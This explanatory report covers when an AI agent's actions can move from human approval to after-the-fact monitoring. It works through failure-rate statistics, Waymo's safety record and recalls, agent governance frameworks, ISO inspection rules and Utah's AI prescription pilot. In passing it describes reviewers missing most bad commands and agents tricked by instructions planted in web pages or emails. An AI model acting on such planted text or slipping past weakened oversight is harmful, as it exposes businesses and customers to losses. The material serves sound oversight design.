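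| Share monitoring avoids (m) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Extra cost of approval (c) | $1 | $50 |
| Break-even failure rate | 6.25% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Clean cases needed | About 48 | About 270,000 |
| Time needed | Less than a day, at 60 a day | About 5,000 years, at one a week |

The manager can be quite wrong about these inputs without changing the conclusion. If approving a refund costs only 25 cents, the shop needs 192 clean cases, which takes three or four days. If the deletion would cost $500,000 instead of $5 million, the record still has to cover about 500 years.

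The most doubtful input is r, because reviewers may catch far less than 90 per cent. If the engineer stops only 13.6 per cent of bad deletions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the break-even rate rises to 1 in 13,600 and the required record shrinks to about 800 years. The requirement falls only because approval prevents fewer bad deletions, not because the deletions are safer, so such a company needs better protection than either approval or monitoring gives it.

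With the same catch rate, there is little reason to require approval for refunds. The shop still recovers half of what the clerks miss, so r falls to about 0.57 and approval saves less than $3 on each bad refund. Monitoring would then be cheaper even if the agent got one in three refunds wrong, though a manager should stop using an agent with that error rate for refunds.

### When one failure could ruin the company

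Average loss is a sensible measure for refunds because the shop makes thousands of them and can pay for the bad ones out of the savings on the rest. But if one failure would destroy a company, it won't be around to cover the loss with later savings.

Suppose losing the database would bankrupt the company, and its agent makes 20 large deletions a day with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, just below the break-even rate. Approval costs $50 per deletion and prevents an average of $45 in losses, so monitoring is cheaper by the formula and would save the company about $36,500 a year. But it would also raise the chance of bankruptcy within ten years from about 7 per cent to 52 per cent, which few owners would accept for that saving.

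The figure for L may also be too low, because the manager may count only the company's own loss. If the company goes bankrupt, its owners lose only what they invested, but its customers lose their records and its suppliers go unpaid.

A better method in such cases is to set a limit on the chance of ruin and calculate the failure rate it allows. If the company makes one deletion a week and will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin over ten years, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 520,000. Showing that would take 1.56 million deletions without a failure, or 30,000 years at one a week. No record can be that long, so the company has to make the loss survivable, for example by keeping a copy of the data where the agent can't reach it.

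### Which cases count as clean

While refunds need approval, most of the agent's mistakes appear as corrections by the clerks, not as lost money. The manager has to count those corrections as failures, because the shop is about to remove the clerk and needs to know how often the agent fails alone. If the manager counted only bad refunds that the shop paid, there might be no failures in the 2,000 past refunds, and the rule of three would put the failure rate of the agent and clerk together below 0.15 per cent. Clerks disagreed with the agent on ten of those refunds, so the upper bound for the agent alone is about 0.85 per cent, nearly six times as high.

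Some corrections are only differences of opinion. Developers of driverless cars have the same problem when a safety driver takes the wheel. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers can analyse the incident afterwards to work out what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. The shop can similarly check whether each corrected refund would have gone to the wrong person. Until somebody has checked, the shop should count the correction as a failure.

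The clerks also miss some bad refunds. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, ten corrections would imply about 74 bad refunds, or 3.7 per cent. To find the others, the shop can have someone thoroughly investigate a random sample, and wait for complaints. If customers usually take up to a month to report a missing refund, the last month's refunds can't count as clean yet.

The refunds in the record may also not be independent. The shop could reach 48 clean refunds in one afternoon, all for kettles from the same faulty batch, which is closer to one case repeated 48 times than to 48 separate cases. If one refund request in 200 is fraudulent, there is also a nearly four in five chance that a run of 48 contains no fraud, and the record would then show only that the agent can pay honest customers. A manager could collect several hundred refunds over two months, including a sale period, and separately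 test the agent with planted fraudulent requests.

Removing the approval requirement may also change conditions. Once fraudsters discover that nobody reads requests beforehand, they may send more fraudulent ones, so the shop's past fraud rate may underestimate the new rate.

The manager also has to decide in advance how many cases to examine. Suppose the agent gets 6.25 per cent of refunds wrong, and the manager restarts the count after every failure until 48 clean refunds come in a row. The agent will reach 48 after about 340 refunds on average, which takes less than six days. Almost any agent will eventually pass if it can keep trying indefinitely. The manager can instead keep counting every case and require a longer record after a failure: about 76 cases in total with one failure, and about 101 with two.

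### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the civil aircraft limit of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

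Their best-known result is that someone who knows only that a piece of software has run for some time without failing should expect no better than even odds that it will run that long again. More generally, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to watch the software run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

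Finding and fixing faults helps less as the work goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a command and control system was tested, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

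Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, developers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

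It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than people. If they caused 20 per cent fewer deaths, a test with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so improvements in them take fewer miles to detect. For reported injuries, a 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles.

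### What driverless cars have shown since

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Showing differences this large takes much less evidence than showing the 20 per cent improvement that Kalra and Paddock considered.

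These are the company's own comparisons, but it publishes the data behind them, and an independent study had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The rate was 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 76 per cent lower in Phoenix. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

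Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo, seventeen years after the project began at Google, acknowledges it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of them. Even the crash comparison was possible only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Similarly, a shop that logs complaints about refunds, but not how many refunds the agent made, can't calculate a complaint rate.

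Waymo's figures also cover only surface streets, not freeways, where it has driven much less. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November 2026, after further incidents, California called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from its freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The good record on city streets could establish little about how the cars would perform on freeways, though the freeway incidents don't contradict it.

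A low average failure rate can also hide a failure that occurs only in unusual conditions. Millions of miles on dry roads, for example, may give no evidence about how a car handles floods. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the defect in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

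### What an update does to the record

A record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may handle familiar requests differently, and the old record can't show which ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair, if done badly, can increase the failure rate without limit, so the only way to regain confidence is to run the changed software for a long time without a failure.

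Some of Waymo's cars, for example, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now handled this situation better than human drivers. But Austin's school district told the regulator of five more incidents that month after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

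Waymo combines miles from all its software versions in its safety figures, because dividing them by version would leave too few to compare. That is reasonable for measuring the whole programme's record so far. The company uses separate tests to decide whether a new version is safe to release. A shop that pooled three years of refunds handled by five different models would know its agents' average performance, but not the current model's.

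The supplier's own history adds some evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula, (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), for the chance of another success after n successes in a row. If the supplier's last eight updates were all safe, the chance that the ninth is safe is 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the updates are alike and that nothing else is known about them. A 10 per cent chance of a bad update may be acceptable for refunds, but not for deletions.

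A new tool weakens the record even if the model stays the same. Suppose the manager lets the refund agent read web pages so that it can look up parcels. The agent may now read text that a fraudster has planted on one of those pages, and none of its past refunds tested how it responds to such text.

The shop can keep using part of the old record by running the new model on the 2,000 stored refund requests and comparing its decisions with the old ones. The earlier review still applies where the decisions match, so someone only has to examine the rest. This works well for a single decision such as a refund, but less well for a long task, because the new model's first step may lead to a situation the old model never saw. After the comparison, the shop can require approval for refunds again until the new model has its own record, which takes a few days.

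It is much harder to build a long enough record for rare actions. Suppose a wrong return period costs the shop $2,000 by the time someone notices, and r, m and c are the same as for refunds. The manager would need 2,400 clean changes, which would take more than six years at one a day. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, no version will make more than about 90 changes. The upper bound on its failure rate then can't fall below 3.3 per cent, well above the break-even rate of 1 in 800, or 0.125 per cent.

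Some suppliers may change a model without much notice, so the log should record which version took each action. Waymo could identify which cars needed the flood recall partly because it knew what software each was running.

### What else can shorten the wait

**Limited release** reduces the loss from a mistake. If the agent first shows a new return period to one customer in a hundred, and someone checks the result before it goes further, a mistake costs about $20 instead of $2,000. The shop then needs only 24 clean changes, or less than a month. The check has to be careful, because a mistake that affects two orders a day may not produce any complaints.

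Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars partly because they expected some uncertainty to remain after every other test. A company can also tighten the limits again when something goes wrong. After the flooding defect was discovered, Waymo restricted when its cars could drive in bad weather while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

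Simulation can produce cases much faster than real work. An engineer could give the agent 270,000 deletion requests on a copy of the database in days instead of 5,000 years. But the rule of three applies only if the simulated requests are as varied as the real ones. If one real request in 1,000 is of a kind the engineer didn't think of, and the agent gets half of those wrong, its true failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, or 45 times the break-even rate, however many simulated requests it has passed.

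Simulation is more convincing when it recreates events that really happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths that Waymo's road mileage can't yet provide. They don't cover crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had.

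**Near misses** are more common than disasters, so their rate is easier to measure. Suppose only one near miss in a hundred would have ended in a lost database. After 2,700 deletions without a near miss, the upper bound on the rate of real losses would be 1 in 90,000. That bound depends on the one-in-a-hundred figure, which the company could check only after losing several databases. Near misses are therefore more useful as a warning than their absence is as reassurance. The Waymo cars that passed school buses hit nobody, so the defect would not have shown up in a record of collisions alone.

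**Records from other organisations** can help if those organisations use the same agent for the same task. A thousand companies each making one deletion a week would reach 270,000 deletions in about five years. They would have to report every failure and keep the same model throughout, which is unlikely because suppliers replace models so often. Their cases also wouldn't be fully independent, since one flaw could affect every copy of the agent at once.

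Prior evidence, such as the supplier's tests or the quality of its engineering, counts for less than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants even odds that software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. A thousand hours without failure hardly change the estimate, so that person must have nearly that much confidence before the test begins. Similarly, if a supplier promises one failure in a million deletions and a company then sees a hundred succeed, the company's confidence in that rate still rests on the promise.

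**A second barrier**, such as an automated check on the agent's requests, could reduce the number of cases needed to show reliability if the check's misses have nothing to do with what fooled the agent. If the agent makes a bad request once in 300 times and the check independently misses one bad request in 300, together they should let through one in 90,000. The company could establish each rate with about 900 cases, using real requests for the agent and planted ones for the check. But the failures may not be independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but by much less than independence would have predicted, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The company could instead measure how often both barriers fail together, but it would again have to wait for rare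 failures.

A barrier that works in a different way is less likely to fail for the same reason. In the early 1990s, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The $5 million deletion would need software nine times as reliable as that limit. If the company keeps a second copy that the agent can't reach, and has shown that restoring it limits the loss to $5,000, the break-even rate becomes 1 in 90. The company then needs 270 clean deletions, which takes about five years at one a week.

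## What rules have been written for moving an action to monitoring?

Moving a type of action from approval to monitoring is called promotion, and moving it back is called demotion. Much of the guidance on promotion gives only a general principle. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of growing autonomy and proposes that agents advance based on demonstrated reliability, but its account of the stages doesn't specify how much reliability is enough. Three other frameworks published in 2026 set conditions that a manager could check against a log, and factories and airlines have used such rules for decades.

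### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives the most exact of the three rules. Its agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It first observes people at work, then writes drafts that a person reviews in a sandbox, then proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts under monitoring. The shop's manager is considering this last step for refunds.

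The rule divides the agent's record into windows, which are blocks of consecutive outputs that don't overlap. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. Promotion then has four conditions:

1. The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. That rate is also at or below a fixed ceiling.
3. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, a set share of the outputs in the latest window reach a minimum score.
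4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records who did so.

The paper doesn't set the size of a window, the ceiling or the minimum score. Suppose the shop uses windows of 300 refunds, which is five days' work, and a ceiling of 1 per cent, or three corrections. It also wants 95 per cent of refunds to score at least 0.8 on a test of whether they follow the shop's refund policy. Two agents might then have these records:

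| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections in window 1 | 12 (4%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Corrections in window 2 | 7 (2.3%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| Corrections in window 3 | 5 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Corrections in window 4 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Lower than three windows earlier? | Yes | No |
| At or below the ceiling? | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds with a good enough score in window 4 | 97% | 99% |
| Result | Passes, if a person authorises it | Fails |

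Agent A passes and agent B fails, even though A needed 26 corrections in 1,200 refunds and B needed only four. Agent B's correction rate hasn't fallen because it was already close to zero. An agent that never needed a correction could never be promoted, since its rate couldn't fall below zero.

Luck also affects the first condition. If an agent steadily gets 0.5 per cent of refunds wrong, its latest window will still have fewer corrections than the window three earlier in nearly four checks out of ten. The condition makes some sense for an agent meant to learn from its user, as this one is. A shop that buys a finished product could leave out this condition and rely on the ceiling.

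The size of the window matters more. The system feeds people's corrections back to the agent, which can change its behaviour within hours, so the agent in window 4 is not quite the same as it was in window 1. Only the latest window describes the agent the shop would be promoting. Two corrections in 300 refunds put the 95 per cent upper bound on the correction rate at about 2 per cent, well below the break-even rate of 6.25 per cent. If the shop had chosen windows of 20, a window without any corrections would leave the bound at 14 per cent, and the rule would still promote the agent.

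The formula also has no term for the harm a mistake could do. Rewording a refund note and stopping a payment to a thief each count as one correction. A manager could even apply the formula to changes in the agent's own permissions, so the shop would have to list separately the actions that always need human approval.

Weber and Taneja tested parts of the system in a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One AI model wrote professional advice and another graded it on six qualities, such as whether it gave a clear next step. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned the professional's material into structured guidance. On a new topic, the average was still 0.930, but the score for a clear next step was 0.770. An organization that requires a quality score before moving an action to monitoring should therefore set a minimum for each quality, because the average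 can be high even when one quality scores poorly.

The pilot didn't test the promotion rule, since Weber and Taneja never moved a skill to monitoring and then checked whether it stayed safe. A model produced the scores before any person had checked the outputs, and Weber and Taneja present them as an illustration, without confidence intervals or significance tests.

### When few corrections mean little checking

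Agent A's record would look the same if the agent had got 15 refunds wrong in every window and the clerks had caught 12 of them, then 7, then 5, then 2. The rule would promote an agent that had not improved, just as the clerks stopped paying attention. From then on, 5 per cent of refunds would be wrong, with nobody to stop them.

Something like this could easily happen. In Anthropic's study, the refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent over a session. If the clerks' catch rate fell as steeply, they would make 70 per cent fewer corrections even if the agent stayed the same. That drop alone would usually satisfy the first condition.

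Weber and Taneja recognise the problem and want organisations to monitor how engaged reviewers are. They recommend regular "seeded checks", which are planted tests. But the promotion formula doesn't include the results, so a manager could follow it exactly and ignore the tests. The shop can fix this by adding a condition, for example that clerks caught at least 80 per cent of the planted bad refunds in the same window.

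Clerks may well fail such a test. If they do, the shop has to rely on a supervisor to investigate a random sample thoroughly. This is slow, but it is needed only once for each promotion.

### Grants that expire

A promotion rule doesn't help much if nobody remembers a year later that the agent was promoted, or why. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a written record for security teams that use AI agents. Each row covers one workflow, such as removing phishing emails, and includes an expiry date and the name of a person who answers for what the agent does.

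Within a row, the team sets autonomy separately for five classes of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. The five levels of autonomy range from no AI involvement to the agent acting alone with audits afterwards. This report uses "promotion" to mean the step from level 2, where a person approves each action, to level 3, where the agent acts alone within stated limits. Only the accountable person may grant it, "however strong the track record".

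The sample rows show what the evidence might look like. In one, an agent can cut a computer off the network when it detects an intrusion, but an analyst must approve each case. After three months of accurate decisions, the agent could be allowed to act alone, though only on high-confidence detections and on no more than five workstations per incident. Two false alarms in three months could lead to approval being required again. In another row, an agent cleans up unused firewall rules every month, and after six months without errors it could be allowed to delete them permanently without approval.

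Zeltser states that these values are invented, and a manager shouldn't copy them without counting cases. A monthly clean-up runs only six times in two quarters, though each run may involve many rules. For the shop, a clean quarter would include about 5,500 refunds but only about 90 changes to a live setting, so it would be strong evidence about refunds but weak evidence about settings.

A row for the shop's refunds might read:

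| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $50 under monitoring |
| Accountable person | The head of customer service |
| Gate | A clerk approves any larger refund, and any that would take the day's total above $3,000 |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | A fraudster could collect up to $3,000 in a day. The payment system enforces the limit |
| What reopens the decision | Two wrong refunds in the supervisor's weekly sample, or a new model or tool |
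| Expiry | Six months |

When a row expires, every action in it that ran without approval, even reading data, needs approval again until the accountable person renews the row. If the head of customer service forgot the date, clerks would have to approve 60 refunds a day and the 60 order searches that go with them, which is an hour's work. Zeltser intends this to be annoying, so that somebody either renews the row or withdraws the agent. But clerks who have to approve 60 harmless searches will probably approve them without checking, and may do the same with the refunds. The shop could exempt the searches from this rule.

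The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices. A trigger such as "two wrong refunds" works only if someone finds the refunds, but the expiry date applies either way. Renewal must be based on the agent's recent record, and Zeltser suggests counting the renewals that went through without such a record. Several such renewals in a row would mean that the expiry date had become a formality.

Another of Zeltser's rules covers agents that read text from outsiders, which may contain hidden instructions. Any action by such an agent that would be costly or hard to reverse should still need human approval, or have tighter limits if approval isn't possible. The refund agent reads customers' emails, so under this rule the shop can move refunds to monitoring only because it has capped them.

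Under the second rule, if an agent can't undo a deletion by itself, the matrix lists the action as a deletion even when a safeguard such as a backup or quarantine would make it recoverable. The team may still allow more autonomy because of the backup, but it records the backup separately. The earlier suggestion that a 30-day delay could move a deletion to a lighter class leads to much the same oversight. Zeltser's method of recording it is safer, because the row will still show that the agent can delete records if somebody later shortens the delay to one day.

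### Promoting the whole agent

The third framework, *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) by security consultant Josh Woodruff, has the most numbers. It gives agents job titles. An Intern only reads and reports. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out after a person approves, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal runs a whole area of work alone. An agent must pass five gates to be promoted, and promotion from Junior to Senior moves its actions from approval to monitoring.

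| Gate | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | At least 4 weeks as a Junior, accuracy above 95%, availability above 99.5% | At least 8 weeks as a Senior, accuracy above 99%, availability above 99.9% |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment, penetration test, configuration audit | The same, plus adversarial testing |
| Business value | Measured against a baseline, with a calculated return | The same |
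| Incidents | No critical incidents, and causes of earlier problems found and fixed | The same |
| Sign-off | Technical owner, business owner and security team | The same, plus a risk committee |

Requiring several signatures makes it harder for a manager who wants faster refunds to promote the agent alone. The incident gate also blocks promotion after a single serious failure, however good the average correction rate is.

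The accuracy figure is much weaker than it looks, because the framework elsewhere describes the same requirement as a "recommendation acceptance rate" above 95 per cent, which measures how often people said yes. Suppose the shop's clerks approve every good refund and refuse 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. An agent that got one refund in three wrong would still pass, with an acceptance rate of 95.5 per cent.

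The framework sets a minimum time but no minimum number of cases. Four weeks would give the shop 1,680 refunds but only 28 changes of setting. If staff rejected one of the 28, the acceptance rate would be 96.4 per cent, although the agent could still be getting as many as one in six wrong. Because the framework promotes an agent, a manager might calculate a single rate for all its actions. The shop's agent proposes 561 actions a day and only one is a change of setting, so staff could reject every such change and the overall rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The shop could avoid this by calculating a rate for each type of action, since a Senior agent may act alone only on approved types, but the published criteria don't require it.

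The framework requires adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to trick the agent, only before an agent becomes a Principal. This is surprisingly late, because the framework lists "Automated customer refund processing (within limits)" as an example of work for a Senior agent. Senior agents do need penetration tests, but these check for ways to break into a system and may not show whether a convincing lie about a broken product could trick the agent into paying a refund.

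As evidence that the approach works, the Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that introduced an agent after a near miss with another automated system. The agent spent two weeks as an Intern and four as a Junior, and staff approved more than 95 per cent of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent had acted without approval. The Alliance has since included the framework in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), part of its wider guidance. This may lead more companies to use the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the thresholds are right.

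### How factories relax inspection

A factory that buys screws by the crate can't measure every screw, so it inspects a sample from each crate and rejects the crate if too many are faulty. The international standard for this, ISO 2859-1, has rules for increasing or reducing inspection as the supplier's record changes. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also covers operations, records and administrative procedures, so the shop could apply it to refunds.

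Inspection starts at a normal level and can become reduced or tightened. According to ISO's 2011 amendment, which the current edition incorporates, a buyer can consider reduced inspection once a running score of recent results reaches 30. Alternatively, the authority responsible for inspection can approve it after ten batches in a row have passed. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the other switches:

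| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to no further inspection | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

In the last case, the buyer stops accepting goods based on samples, which penalizes the supplier rather than rewarding it.

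Inspection can be reduced after ten good batches, but one bad batch ends the reduction. ISO describes the switch to tighter inspection as an automatic protection for the consumer, while the switch to lighter inspection is at the authority's discretion. The rules differ because relaxing inspection by mistake lets faulty goods through, while tightening it by mistake wastes some of the inspectors' time.

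Suppose the shop treats each day's 60 refunds as a batch, holds the payments until evening, and has a supervisor investigate 20 of them. The day passes if all 20 are right. After ten good days, the supervisor might check only eight a day, and after one bad day go back to 20. An agent that gets 2 per cent of refunds wrong has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing ten days in a row. If the supervisor checked only two refunds a day, the same agent would have a 67 per cent chance. "Ten batches in a row" therefore means little until the sample size is set, and the standard has tables for setting it.

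This arrangement also lets the shop approve some refunds instead of all or none. The AI frameworks mostly treat promotion as a single step, after which no person sees an action before it takes effect. Under the standard, a good record leads to a smaller sample. The 2026 edition also lets buyers skip inspecting some batches, provided the producer and the product have both qualified and the skipped batches are chosen at random. Because the choice is random, suppliers can't tell which batches will be inspected and have to keep them all good.

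ISO intends the rules for a continuing series of batches long enough for the switches to operate, so they don't cover an action like deleting a database. It also intends them for one producer using one production process, with a buyer applying them separately to each process. A new AI model is arguably a new process, so ten good days under the old model shouldn't count towards reduced inspection of the new one.

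Airlines have a comparable system for engines. A twin-engine airliner must normally stay within a set flying time of an airport where it could land on one engine. Under rules known as ETOPS, regulators allow longer distances if engines of that type, on that type of aircraft, have rarely shut down in flight. Regulators measure shutdowns per hour of engine operation, so a small fleet can't look safe just because it has flown little. Shutdowns are much more common than crashes, since an aircraft that loses one engine can usually land on the other, so regulators can learn from them without waiting for accidents. The nearest equivalent for the shop would be the rate at which the payment system blocks bad refunds the agent attempts.

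### Which numbers rest on evidence

| Rule | What is counted | Minimum volume | Who authorises promotion | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Outputs that a person corrected, and a quality score if there is one | Four windows, of any size | A person, on the record | Too many corrections, or unfamiliar inputs |
| Zeltser | Events the team chooses, such as false alarms | None. The samples use one or two quarters | The accountable person | A listed event or the expiry date |
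| Cloud Security Alliance | Recommendations that people accepted, and critical incidents | Four weeks, with no number of cases | Technical owner, business owner and security team | A significant incident, for agents at the top level |
| ISO | Batches that passed a sample inspection | Ten batches in a row, or a score of 30 | The authority responsible for inspection | One failed batch |

All four rules require a person or authority to agree before oversight is relaxed, so a good record never leads to promotion automatically. All four also allow autonomy to be withdrawn, usually on less evidence than was needed to grant it. The shop can adopt these features with some confidence because they don't depend on any particular threshold and they follow from the consequences of the two possible mistakes.

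There is much less reason to trust the numbers in these rules. Weber and Taneja say that comparing windows three apart allows for normal variation but still detects real improvement, but they report no data on other gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't explain why it chose 95 per cent or four weeks. None of the three AI frameworks reports how often promoted actions later went wrong, the evidence needed to justify a threshold.

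The factory standard's figure of ten batches is partly a convention too. An older American military standard used the same number, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*. But the factory standard includes tables of the risk that a sampling plan will accept a bad batch or reject a good one, so its users can work out what the rule would do before they adopt it. They can't do this for a rule based on a 95 per cent acceptance rate unless someone has measured how many bad requests the reviewers accept.

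No threshold in the table depends on the cost of a mistake. An error rate of 5 per cent, if that is what 95 per cent accuracy meant, would be acceptable for $40 refunds, where the break-even rate is 6.25 per cent. For changes to the return period, where it is 1 in 800, the same threshold would be 40 times too loose. The shop should therefore borrow the structure of these rules and calculate its own numbers. Its rule for refunds might be:

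> The agent may pay refunds of up to $50 without approval if a supervisor has fully investigated 300 refunds, chosen at random from the past two months, and found that the agent alone would have got no more than three wrong. All 300 must come from the current model. The agent must also have refused a set of planted fraudulent requests. The head of customer service signs the permission, which ends after six months or when the model or its tools change.

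Three errors in 300 cases put the upper bound on the agent's error rate at about 2.6 per cent, less than half the break-even rate. Investigating the 300 cases at five minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $750. Approval costs the shop $60 a day in staff time and customers' waiting, so the investigation would pay for itself in about two weeks if the agent made almost no mistakes, and somewhat later if it made a few.

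## How has staged approval worked for AI prescription renewals in Utah?

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing a written rule for moving a medical decision from approval to monitoring. An AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. Doctors approve its decisions at first, and are meant to check only a sample once it has a good enough record. Utah allows this through a regulatory sandbox, which waives certain rules for one company for a limited time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each agreement, and the profession's regulator must also sign it.

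### What Doctronic's AI may do

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract both sides signed in October 2025. Under it, a patient who needs more blood pressure tablets proves her identity and uploads a photo of the bottle or label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If it judges the renewal appropriate, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If her answers conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the request to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who is told that the renewal came from an AI.

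The AI can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, even if a patient or doctor asks it to. It could originally renew 192 medicines, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum. They ranged from allergy tablets to blood thinners. The state has since removed two from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets.

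The state doesn't regard any of these limits as permanent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "Nothing is excluded forever", though it requires more evidence for riskier uses.

### Who counts towards the first 250

The contract has three phases. In phase one, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals itself and doctors review each of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, which is unusually thorough monitoring. The contract sets no deadline for these reviews, so a patient could take the wrong tablets for some time before a doctor looks at her case. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

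Reports differ on how long phase one lasts. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026) lists 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while the JAMA Health Forum article lists 250 patients. The signed contract set the threshold at 250 patients in total, but the state later amended it. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

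The amendment is a clear improvement, because under the original rule blood thinners could also have moved to monitoring after 250 patients renewed allergy tablets. But the groups are still broad. The contract's list puts cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, in the same group as hydroxychloroquine, which treats lupus.

The contract also requires Doctronic to report how often its doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum, so the office has to judge whether the agreement rate is good enough. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework has the opposite problem, because it sets an acceptance rate but no minimum number of cases.

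### What Legion Health's thresholds would show

Utah's next agreement, with Legion Health, does set a rate at which doctors must agree with the AI. The AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled drugs. It must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI can move through the stages only if doctors agree with it on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

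Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage, because five in 250 would be exactly 98 per cent agreement and it must exceed that to pass. With four disagreements, the 95 per cent upper bound on the disagreement rate is just under 3.7 per cent, or about one renewal in 27, calculated by the same method that gives the rule of three. The second stage allows nine disagreements in 1,000, which lowers the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

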